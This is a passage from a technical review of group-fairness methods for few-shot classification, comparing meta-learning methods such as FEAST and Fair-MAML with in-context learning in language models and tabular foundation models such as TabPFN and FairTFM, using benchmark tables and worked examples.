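The table compares FEAST with earlier methods on the Adult, crime and bank marketing data, divided by country, state and date respectively, with five examples of each class. Each cell gives the parity gap and then the odds gap, both calculated from average scores as in the retest of Fair-MAML.

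| Method | Adult | Crime | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training with a fairness constraint | 0.365, 0.513 | 0.390, 0.692 | 0.248, 0.659 |
| Covariance constraint, one shared weight | 0.339, 0.432 | 0.503, 0.871 | 0.207, 0.585 |
| Covariance constraint, a weight per task | 0.261, 0.461 | 0.402, 0.784 | 0.210, 0.585 |
| FEAST | 0.258, 0.355 | 0.203, 0.309 | 0.190, 0.524 |

FEAST had the smallest fairness gaps on all three datasets, with accuracy within 1.5 points of pooled training. Its lead is large only on the crime data, where each state has few communities. On Adult, its parity gap matches that of the covariance method with a weight per task. That method did no better than pooled training on the crime data, although it clearly beat pooled training in its own paper, which measured the gap as a difference in selection rates.

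Choosing the auxiliary set at random or leaving out the matching term made the results less fair. A weight γ of about 0.5 generally worked best, and continuing to enlarge the auxiliary set brought no further gain. The test tasks came from only six countries, eight states and five dates. The bank tasks are also unusually alike, since they cover different months and weekdays of one bank's marketing.

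### A retest on stress detection

Shelke and colleagues retested these methods in 2025 on detecting stress in recordings of people giving stressful speeches. The groups were men and women. The three datasets had 128, 101 and 53 participants, of whom only 34, 35 and 13 were women. The table averages their results over nine settings (each dataset with one, three and five examples).

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
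|---|---|---|
| MAML | 60% | 0.18 |
| Fair-MAML | 59% | 0.25 |
| Covariance constraint | 60% | 0.23 |
| FEAST | 58% | 0.12 |
| FairM2S (Shelke and colleagues) | 68% | 0.11 |

Fair-MAML had a larger gap than plain MAML in all nine settings, the covariance constraint in seven, and FEAST in only one. This is weak evidence of a failed replication for the two older methods, because the standard deviations over five runs are often as large as the gaps. A small gap at 58% accuracy is also unimpressive, since a classifier that always answered "stressed" would be right about 59% of the time and have a gap of zero.

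FairM2S extends Fair-MAML by penalising the equalized odds gap in both the inner and outer steps. It also removes the component of each outer update that lies along the difference between the two groups' gradients. Its equalized odds gap was 0.43 in one setting, so it isn't reliable either. The test tasks in these experiments came from the same dataset as the training tasks, so the experiments test learning from few people more than transfer between places. Other recent work adds the fairness objective to pretraining on a much larger scale. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* evaluates one such model on 120 census tasks that were not used in training.

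### What "related" has to mean

Sharing fairness information between tasks helps only when the gap between groups is similar in each, and tasks on the same subject can have different gaps. Suppose a developer has five positive cases per group, so the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.25, and averages that gap with an equally noisy one from an earlier task. If the true gaps are equal, the standard error falls to 0.18. If they differ by 0.5, the typical error rises to 0.31. Averaging reduces the typical error only if the true gaps differ by less than about 0.36. With 100 positive cases per group, that limit would be 0.08.

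A developer with very little data can gain from a fairly loose relation but can't check it, because five cases are too few to tell a gap of 0.36 from no gap.

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows the limits of encodings meant to be fair for every task. When two tasks have different labels for the same population, and the groups' base rates differ in at least one task, no encoding can allow perfect predictions in both tasks and also ensure that every classifier built on it meets equalized odds in both.

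For example, suppose an encoding lets a lender predict repayment perfectly and an insurer predict claims perfectly. The lender could still use the encoding to approve loans for the people predicted to make claims. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B make claims, and these rates don't depend on whether people repay loans, the lender would approve 60% of the people in A who would repay and 30% of those in B.

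The theorem concerns a guarantee against every possible user, including a malicious one. An honest developer who adapts a model under a fairness constraint can do better, but needs information about the new task, which in few-shot learning means K labels. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more optimistic result, deriving approximate guarantees for unknown tasks, but its exact guarantee holds only when the groups have equal base rates. Otherwise, an encoding must lose some fairness or some ability to separate positives from negatives.

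### When every task has the same collection bias

When lenders all reject the same kind of applicant, their records contain the same pattern, and a method trained on all of them will learn that pattern as if it were fact.

In *FLEA*, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) study the case where only some sources are bad. Their algorithm compares every pair of datasets by the largest differences any one classifier could have in accuracy and demographic parity gap between them, and by the difference in group shares. It then drops the datasets that are far from most of the others. They prove that, with enough data, the remaining records give accurate estimates of error and unfairness if more than half of the sources are clean, which means at least 13 of 25 courts. They note that the problem is unsolvable in general if half or more are harmful. If every court has the same bias, the datasets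 look alike and the filter finds nothing to remove.

The theorem also requires the total variation distance between clean sources to be below 1/18 of the smaller group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this limit is about 0.006, far less than the usual difference between two hospitals or states.

An experiment on recommender systems gives more direct evidence that unfairness carries over from one dataset to another. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Knowledge Transfer*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the covariance constraint) used people's activity on one service to improve recommendations on another. The transfer widened the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. Reducing the disparity in the source data narrowed the gap, but it was still wider than with no transfer. They attribute the remaining increase to some groups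 benefiting less from the transfer, such as rural users, who may have little history with delivery or ride-hailing services.

That source data was unequal, which is a different problem from a selection process that leaves some people out of every dataset. Slack, Zhao, Wang and their co-authors did not test K-shot methods on tasks that share a collection bias.

### When the new task has different base rates

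Asiaee and Aryan's theorem also applies to a borrowed model. If the only change is in the base rates within groups, equalized odds still holds but demographic parity generally doesn't. Equal positive predictive value still holds only if the groups have the same ratio of true to false positive rates, or if the new base rates satisfy a particular equation.

The covariance constraint behaves like demographic parity here. Suppose that in both groups positives lie at an average signed distance of 1 and negatives at −1, and that every base rate in the earlier tasks was 50%. Each group's average is then zero, and so is the covariance. In the new task, A's base rate is still 50% but only 20% of B is positive, so B's average falls to −0.6. With groups of equal size, the covariance becomes −0.15. The classifier still treats positives the same in both groups, and does the same for negatives, but the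 local step will raise B's scores and create a gap in error rates.

Labels from five people in B are too few to reveal a change in the base rate, since an estimate of 20% would have a standard error of 18 points. A developer who expects base rates to differ should therefore borrow from models trained for equalized odds, or collect unlabelled records from the new place. The crime benchmark can't be used to test this advice, because its median split gives every state the same base rate.

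### When no earlier task recorded the attribute

If the earlier tasks recorded sex and the new one must be fair by age, a starting point that is fair by sex may be very unfair by age. For example, a classifier that approves 80% of people under 40 and 20% of everyone else can have identical approval rates for men and women if the two sexes have the same mix of ages.

FEAST depends directly on the attribute, because its matching term pairs a local example only with auxiliary examples that have the same group code. If the code 1 meant "woman" in the earlier tasks and "over 40" in the new one, the method would match people over 40 with women. Zhao, Wang and their co-authors kept one attribute throughout each dataset (sex in Adult, race in the crime data, marital status in the bank data), so their experiments do not test for this failure.

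The closest positive evidence comes from language models. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) trains one model to steer a language model's decisions towards fairness, and uses it without adjustment on three tasks and four sensitive attributes. The trained model narrowed the fairness gaps in every task compared with a single answer and with a majority vote over 32 answers, without a loss of accuracy. This is good evidence of transfer between tasks, but weaker evidence about new attributes. A language model is trained on a lot of text about sex, race, age and religion before any fairness training, whereas a small network trained on 30 states' crime records has information only about the attribute in those records.

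## Pretrained models that classify from a few examples

Fair-MAML and its successors adjust a small network's parameters for each new task. In-context learning, now the main form of few-shot classification, uses a large pretrained model whose parameters stay fixed. The developer puts the labelled examples and the case that needs a label into the model's input, and the model predicts the label.

A language model takes text, so the developer turns each record into a sentence ("age is 41, hours per week is 38") followed by a question and its answer. A tabular foundation model takes the rows of a table directly. Pretraining on text or on many other tables replaces Fair-MAML's training on data from the 25 other states. The developer doesn't have to train a model, and can use the same one for every task.

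Prompts often contain fewer labelled examples than the developer has, because long prompts cost money or do not fit. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) warns that a full table can exceed the million tokens (word fragments) that Anthropic's Claude models accept. At a price of $5 per million input tokens, a 10,000-token prompt costs 5 cents, or $5,000 for 100,000 people. A prompt may therefore hold eight examples that somebody picked from 40,000. An experiment with such a prompt shows how well eight examples can guide a model, but not what to do when a group has only eight labelled examples.

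### Language models compared with ordinary classifiers

*VRLLM* (2026) had several generations of language models score 10,000 transactions with no labelled examples, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models. But it gave the transactions only 266 different scores, and some older models gave fewer than 50. *VRLLM* concludes that fine-grained scores still require training on the task. Coarse scores also limit how precisely thresholds can be adjusted for fairness. If a fifth of a group's positives share one score, moving the threshold past that score changes the group's true positive rate by 20 percentage points.

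In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight fairness methods for ordinary classifiers with eight that work through a language model's prompt, using the Adult, COMPAS and Taiwan credit data. The methods for ordinary classifiers were 48% to 60% fairer, depending on the measure, and 11% more accurate. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but Li and colleagues report the same pattern with stronger models.

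Earlier studies had reported good results for language models, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers from every combination of group and label. On Adult, a classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes would select 35% of men and 25.5% of women, because their base rates differ. On a balanced test set, it would select 45% of each.

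Balancing can also shrink a measured gap in true positive rates, because it reduces noise. A test set of 1,000 people in Adult's real proportions has about 36 high-earning women. Even if the classifier above had the same true positive rate for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points. With 250 high earners of each sex, the average would be about 3 points.

The comparison does not show what to do when labels are scarce, because the ordinary classifiers trained on thousands of records while the language models saw a small selection from them. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the full training set, it became competitive with the ordinary methods but not significantly fairer.

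Very small language models can look fair because they predict no better than chance. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, gave zero, four or eight examples to models with one or two billion parameters. On Adult, the models performed at chance level without examples and had almost no racial gap. Adding examples increased both accuracy and the racial gap.

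### Which examples go into the prompt

If examples can introduce a gap, choosing them better may narrow it. In *SMITE*, Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025) choose a set of examples for each batch of people to classify.

1. For each person in the batch, find the most similar labelled people of the same sex.
2. Use the closest one as a stand-in, since that person's outcome is known.
3. Put some of the other neighbours in the prompt, ask the model to classify the stand-ins, and calculate α × (share of wrong answers) + (1 − α) × (gap in selection rates), where α sets the balance between accuracy and fairness.
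4. Add a neighbour for the person whose current examples give the worst result, and repeat. Keep the set with the lowest total error.

Chhikara and colleagues report that their method was more accurate and fairer than the baselines with four language models. They drew on 43,869 labelled records from the Adult dataset, so a close neighbour was usually available. With ten labelled people from a group, the closest might be a poor stand-in, and the same ten would have to supply both the stand-ins and the examples.

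Two older studies tested simpler ways of choosing examples. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, gave five language models four or eight examples and tested taking all of them from the minority group. They also developed a search that clusters the training data, tests sets of examples on separate labelled records, and keeps the examples that score best on accuracy and fairness. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on Adult when half of the examples were high earners. The equalized odds gap here is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

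| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Random, half women | 73.1% | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Random, all women | 73.3% | 0.158 | 0.186 |
| Eight from the search, half women | 73.4% | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Eight from the search, all women | 77.9% | 0.066 | 0.109 |

Putting women first barely improved on an even split when the examples were random. Combining it with the search gave a larger gain, but the search needs plenty of labelled women. The published rates are multiples of 1/128, which implies a test set of 256 men and 256 women. With that many people, a gap in selection rates has a standard error of about 4 points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

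Hu and colleagues also tried changing only the recorded sex in the examples. When they relabelled women as men, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Relabelling men as women raised it from 0.51 to 0.59. Part of the benefit therefore came from the word "female" in the prompt, without any new information about women's records. A developer could get that part without collecting more data, but it would not correct the model where it has learned the wrong pattern for women.

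Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, found less consistent gains. They tested seven language models, some in several versions, on three tasks: guessing occupations from biographies, judging the mood of tweets and detecting toxic posts. Each prompt had either no examples or ten. Adding random examples improved performance about 70% of the time and worsened fairness about 60% of the time. Taking all ten examples from the same group as the person being classified was worst for both performance and fairness. Examples similar to the case being classified worked best on average, though prompts with no examples were slightly fairer.

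They picked the ten examples from training sets as large as 183,638 biographies, and admit that this is hardly a few-shot setting: "If we indeed have hundreds or thousands of examples, train a model!"

### Pretraining on synthetic tables

TabPFN, from Hollmann and colleagues, is the best-known tabular foundation model. Its developers generated millions of artificial tables from random causal models, in which some columns influence others and one column is the label. They trained TabPFN on these tables to predict the labels of some rows when given the labels of the others. It thereby learned a general procedure for predicting labels from labelled rows, which it applies to a real table in one pass.

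The artificial tables used in pretraining determine what the model assumes when it has few examples. In the simplest task, the model is given N people, K of them positive, and predicts the probability that the next person is positive. If every base rate is equally common in pretraining, the best prediction is the rule of succession, (K + 1)/(N + 2). If most base rates lie near 20%, a typical result is (K + 2)/(N + 10).

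| Labelled people | Every base rate equally common | Most base rates near 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 positive | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 40 of 40 positive | 0.98 | 0.84 |

With a threshold of one half, the second model accepts people like those in the sample of 40 and rejects people like those in the sample of 4, though everyone in both samples was positive. Pretraining therefore affects predictions most for the groups with the fewest examples. It helps those groups if the pretraining tasks resemble their situation and hurts them otherwise.

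Specialised tabular models are much more accurate than language models on ordinary tables. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) reports 85.7% accuracy on Adult for TabPFN and 76.0% for a language model with 13 billion parameters. It also lists 77.9% for Hu's method, but on a balanced test set. Always answering "low income" would be right about 76% of the time with Adult's real proportions but only 50% on the balanced set, so the 77.9% is a stronger result than it looks next to the other two.

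### Choosing examples by uncertainty about the group

Kenfack and colleagues tested three ways to prepare the examples for tabular models. One takes equal numbers from each group. Another, correlation removal, subtracts from each feature the part that a straight-line formula can predict from the sensitive attribute. The last keeps only people whose group is hard to guess from their other features:

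1. Set aside 20% of the records, and use half of them to train a classifier that estimates p, the probability that a person belongs to group 1.
2. On the other half, measure |s − p|, where s is the person's real group (0 or 1). Take the value that 95% of these errors stay below as a limit, τ.
3. For each candidate example, check whether |0 − p| and |1 − p| are both at most τ. If so, neither group can be ruled out, and the person stays. Otherwise the person is dropped.

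If τ is 0.8, a person with p = 0.7 stays, because the two distances are 0.7 and 0.3. A person with p = 0.95 goes. (By this formula, demanding more than 95% coverage raises τ and keeps more people. Kenfack and colleagues describe the setting as working the other way round, so anyone using the method should check which way it runs.)

Selecting examples that reveal little about group membership is meant to keep a model from learning to treat groups differently. On census income data, TabPFN predicted a person's sex with 77% accuracy from ordinary examples and 51% from the selected ones.

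The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for TabPFN on all eight benchmarks.

| Prediction | Random examples | Equal numbers per group | Uncertain group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.5 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Employment | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Public health insurance | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 8.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Moving house | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Diabetes | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
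| German credit | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Attractiveness (celebrity photos) | 12.0 | 13.2 | 3.5 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty was the strongest method overall. It narrowed the gap in selection rates on seven of the eight tasks and usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. It did less well on equal opportunity, which improved on five tasks and clearly worsened on two. Many of the differences are smaller than their standard deviations, which range from about 1 to 5 points.

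Using equal numbers from each group made little difference. Kenfack and colleagues infer that under-representation alone does not explain the gaps. But six of the eight tasks compare men and women, who appear in fairly similar numbers in census data, so there was little imbalance to correct. The result is weak evidence about a group that supplies 5% of the records.

Correlation removal made predictions less fair. It widened the gap in selection rates on the income data from 14 to 27 points, because the transformed features revealed each person's group. Suppose the method adds 0.75 to every man's age and subtracts 0.75 from every woman's. Ages that were whole numbers now end in .75 for men and .25 for women, and a flexible model can detect the difference. TabPFN recovered the group with 100% accuracy on all eight datasets. Transforming only the labelled examples, not the new cases, removed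 most of the leak and improved fairness.

The uncertainty method discards typical members of a group, whose features make them easy to identify. In a small group, these may be most of the few examples available. However, the method can train its group classifier on people with no recorded outcome, because the classifier needs only features and group membership.

### FairTFM: a random column as the sensitive attribute

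Selecting examples does not change the model, which was pretrained for accuracy alone. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, by Kenfack and other colleagues, describes FairTFM, which makes fairness part of the pretraining and needs no real data on sex, race or age.

1. Generate an artificial table with 150 rows, six features and a yes/no label.
2. Pick one feature at random, take it out of the table and treat it as the sensitive attribute. If it is a continuous number, cut it into groups of random sizes. One cut might put 60% of rows in the first group, and the next might divide the remaining 40% in half.
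3. Split the rows into context rows, which show the label and the group, and query rows, which show neither.
4. Pass all the rows through a transformer (the type of network that language models also use), which produces a representation of each query row.
5. From that representation, one small network predicts the label and another predicts the group.
6. Improve both predictions, but reverse the sign of the group predictor's correction before it reaches the transformer. Then start again with a new table, 300,000 times in all.

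The reversal in step 6 makes the group predictor an adversary, as in LAFTR. In effect, the transformer minimises

(loss on the label) − λ × (loss on the group)

where λ sets the weight on fairness. Suppose that raising some parameter by a small amount would cut the label loss by 0.1 units and the group loss by 0.2, because the parameter makes use of a proxy. With λ = 0.1, raising it changes the total by −0.1 + 0.02 = −0.08, so training raises it. With λ = 0.7 the change is −0.1 + 0.14 = +0.04, and training lowers it, giving up some accuracy to hide the group.

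Every column is the sensitive attribute in some tables and an ordinary feature in others, so the model learns to suppress whichever attribute the context rows mark, rather than to ignore certain columns. A bank can mark sex for one decision and age for the next. Fair-MAML and FEAST are more limited because they require all the earlier tasks to record the attribute of interest. The bank still needs to know the group membership of people in the labelled examples, but not of new applicants.

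The main test covered 120 census tasks: five predictions, three sensitive attributes and eight American states. The table averages over all of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Equalized odds gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
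| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.025 |

FairTFM's fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of TabPFN 2.5, and its accuracy was 5% to 11% lower. The published range for the accuracy loss starts at 2%, but that figure is relative to XGBoost. Some of the loss may be due to FairTFM's deliberately small size. A network of the same design without the fairness parts was about as accurate as FairTFM with λ = 0.7, but had larger gaps.

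On 12 further tasks from six other benchmarks, which bring the total to 132, the gap in selection rates fell from 0.097 for TabPFN 2.5 to 0.049 for FairTFM with λ = 0.7 and 0.011 with λ = 25. Accuracy also fell, from 79.3% to 75.2% and 70.8%. The smallest gap is not impressive by itself, because giving everyone the most common label would leave no gap. But FairTFM with λ = 25 still ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 74% of the time, while labelling everyone the same could do no better than 50%.

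Methods that train a new classifier for each task remain competitive. With exponentiated gradient, the constrained training method that performed well under injected bias, XGBoost reached 77.7% accuracy and a selection gap of 0.062 on the 12 tasks. In a test on Alabama income data with age as the sensitive attribute, exponentiated gradient gave better trade-offs than FairTFM on equalized odds and equal opportunity. But trying every setting on the 12 tasks took 1,188 training runs, while FairTFM needs only a choice of λ.

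FairPFN, which Robertson and colleagues published in 2025, aims instead for counterfactual fairness, meaning that a prediction should stay the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from group membership had changed too. It trains on artificial tables with both biased and fair outcomes, and learns to predict the fair ones. In the census tests, it had the smallest gap in selection rates but the worst ranking of any model. That comparison is partly unfair to FairPFN, because the test scored the models on recorded outcomes, which FairPFN does not try to reproduce.

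### Biases from pretraining

A language model's predictions can differ between groups even before it sees any examples. In Hu's test, half of the men and half of the women had high incomes. With no examples, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for about 38% of the men and 15% of the women. Some of this gap may come from features such as occupation rather than from sex itself, but none of it can come from labelled examples. Eight well-chosen examples reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

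Models pretrained on artificial tables have not been fairer in practice, even though these tables contain no women or men and so can't teach a model stereotypes. TabPFN 2.5 had slightly larger gaps than XGBoost in some of the census comparisons, probably because it reproduces the patterns in the labelled rows at least as faithfully. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji also tested TabDPT, which they thought might have picked up more bias because it was pretrained on real tables. It often did as well as or better than the models trained on artificial tables.

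Training on the artificial tables can still lead a model to assume something wrong about a small group, as in the base rate example. An ordinary tabular model also learns from these tables to treat the labels in its input as correct, so label bias affects it as it does any other classifier.

### How scarce the minority's examples were

Nearly all of these experiments had plenty of labelled people from every group, even when the prompt was short.

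| Study | Examples in the input | Labelled records to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 10 | Up to 183,638 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 or 8 | The Adult training data |
| Chhikara and colleagues | A set for each batch | 43,869 (Adult), 4,278 (COMPAS) |
| Kenfack and colleagues | About 630 to 10,000 | The same, or more |
| *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* | About 2,800 to 9,600 (census tasks) | The same |

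Kenfack and colleagues varied the number of examples from 100 to 5,000. Accuracy rose steeply at first, while unfairness rose slightly and levelled off after about 700 examples. Choosing examples by uncertainty gave the smallest fairness gaps at every size. But they reduced the size of the whole set rather than one group's share of it, so 100 examples could still include 50 women.

The 120 census tasks include a natural case of scarcity in Maine, one of the eight states, where fewer than 2% of residents are Black. In a table of 3,500 people, Black residents would supply at most about 56 labelled examples and 14 test cases. The average over all 120 tasks doesn't show how FairTFM did in Maine, and 14 test cases are too few to measure a gap anyway.

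*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Liu and colleagues gave TabPFN and several ordinary classifiers only 500 labelled rows, drawn either from intact data or from data with 70% of one group removed: wealthier older customers in bank records, minority students with high test scores in law school records, and women with long working hours in the Adult dataset. The table shows the equalized odds gap with and without the removal.

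| Data | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.49 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.39 | 0.43 → 0.33 |
| Law school | 0.49 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.41 → 0.27 |
| Adult | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.37 |

(A fourth dataset, on heart disease, has only 303 patients by their own count, so a sample of 500 could not have consisted of different people.)

TabPFN was the most accurate model on the bank data and about as accurate as the others on the other two datasets. If pretraining made up for the missing people, TabPFN's gap should have widened less than the other models' gaps. On Adult, the only dataset where the removal did harm, its gap widened about as much as the random forest's and less than logistic regression's. On the law school data, TabPFN was less fair than the random forest before and after the removal.

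Liu and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives little or no fairness benefit under this kind of selection, and suggest that it cannot replace data from people who are systematically missing. The evidence is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. The removal depended on outcomes as well as group, so it changed the number of examples, the base rates and who was typical of each group. The removal also narrowed the gaps on two datasets for every model, which is hard to explain by scarcity. The figures are averages of five runs with no measure of spread, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

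FairTFM would suit a cleaner test because its pretraining tables have only 150 rows each and some of their random groups are small. A researcher could keep 150 labelled people in the context, lower one group's share from half to 5%, and use the same large test set throughout. If the context contained nobody from that group, the sensitive attribute would have the same value in every row, and FairTFM would have no information about what to suppress.
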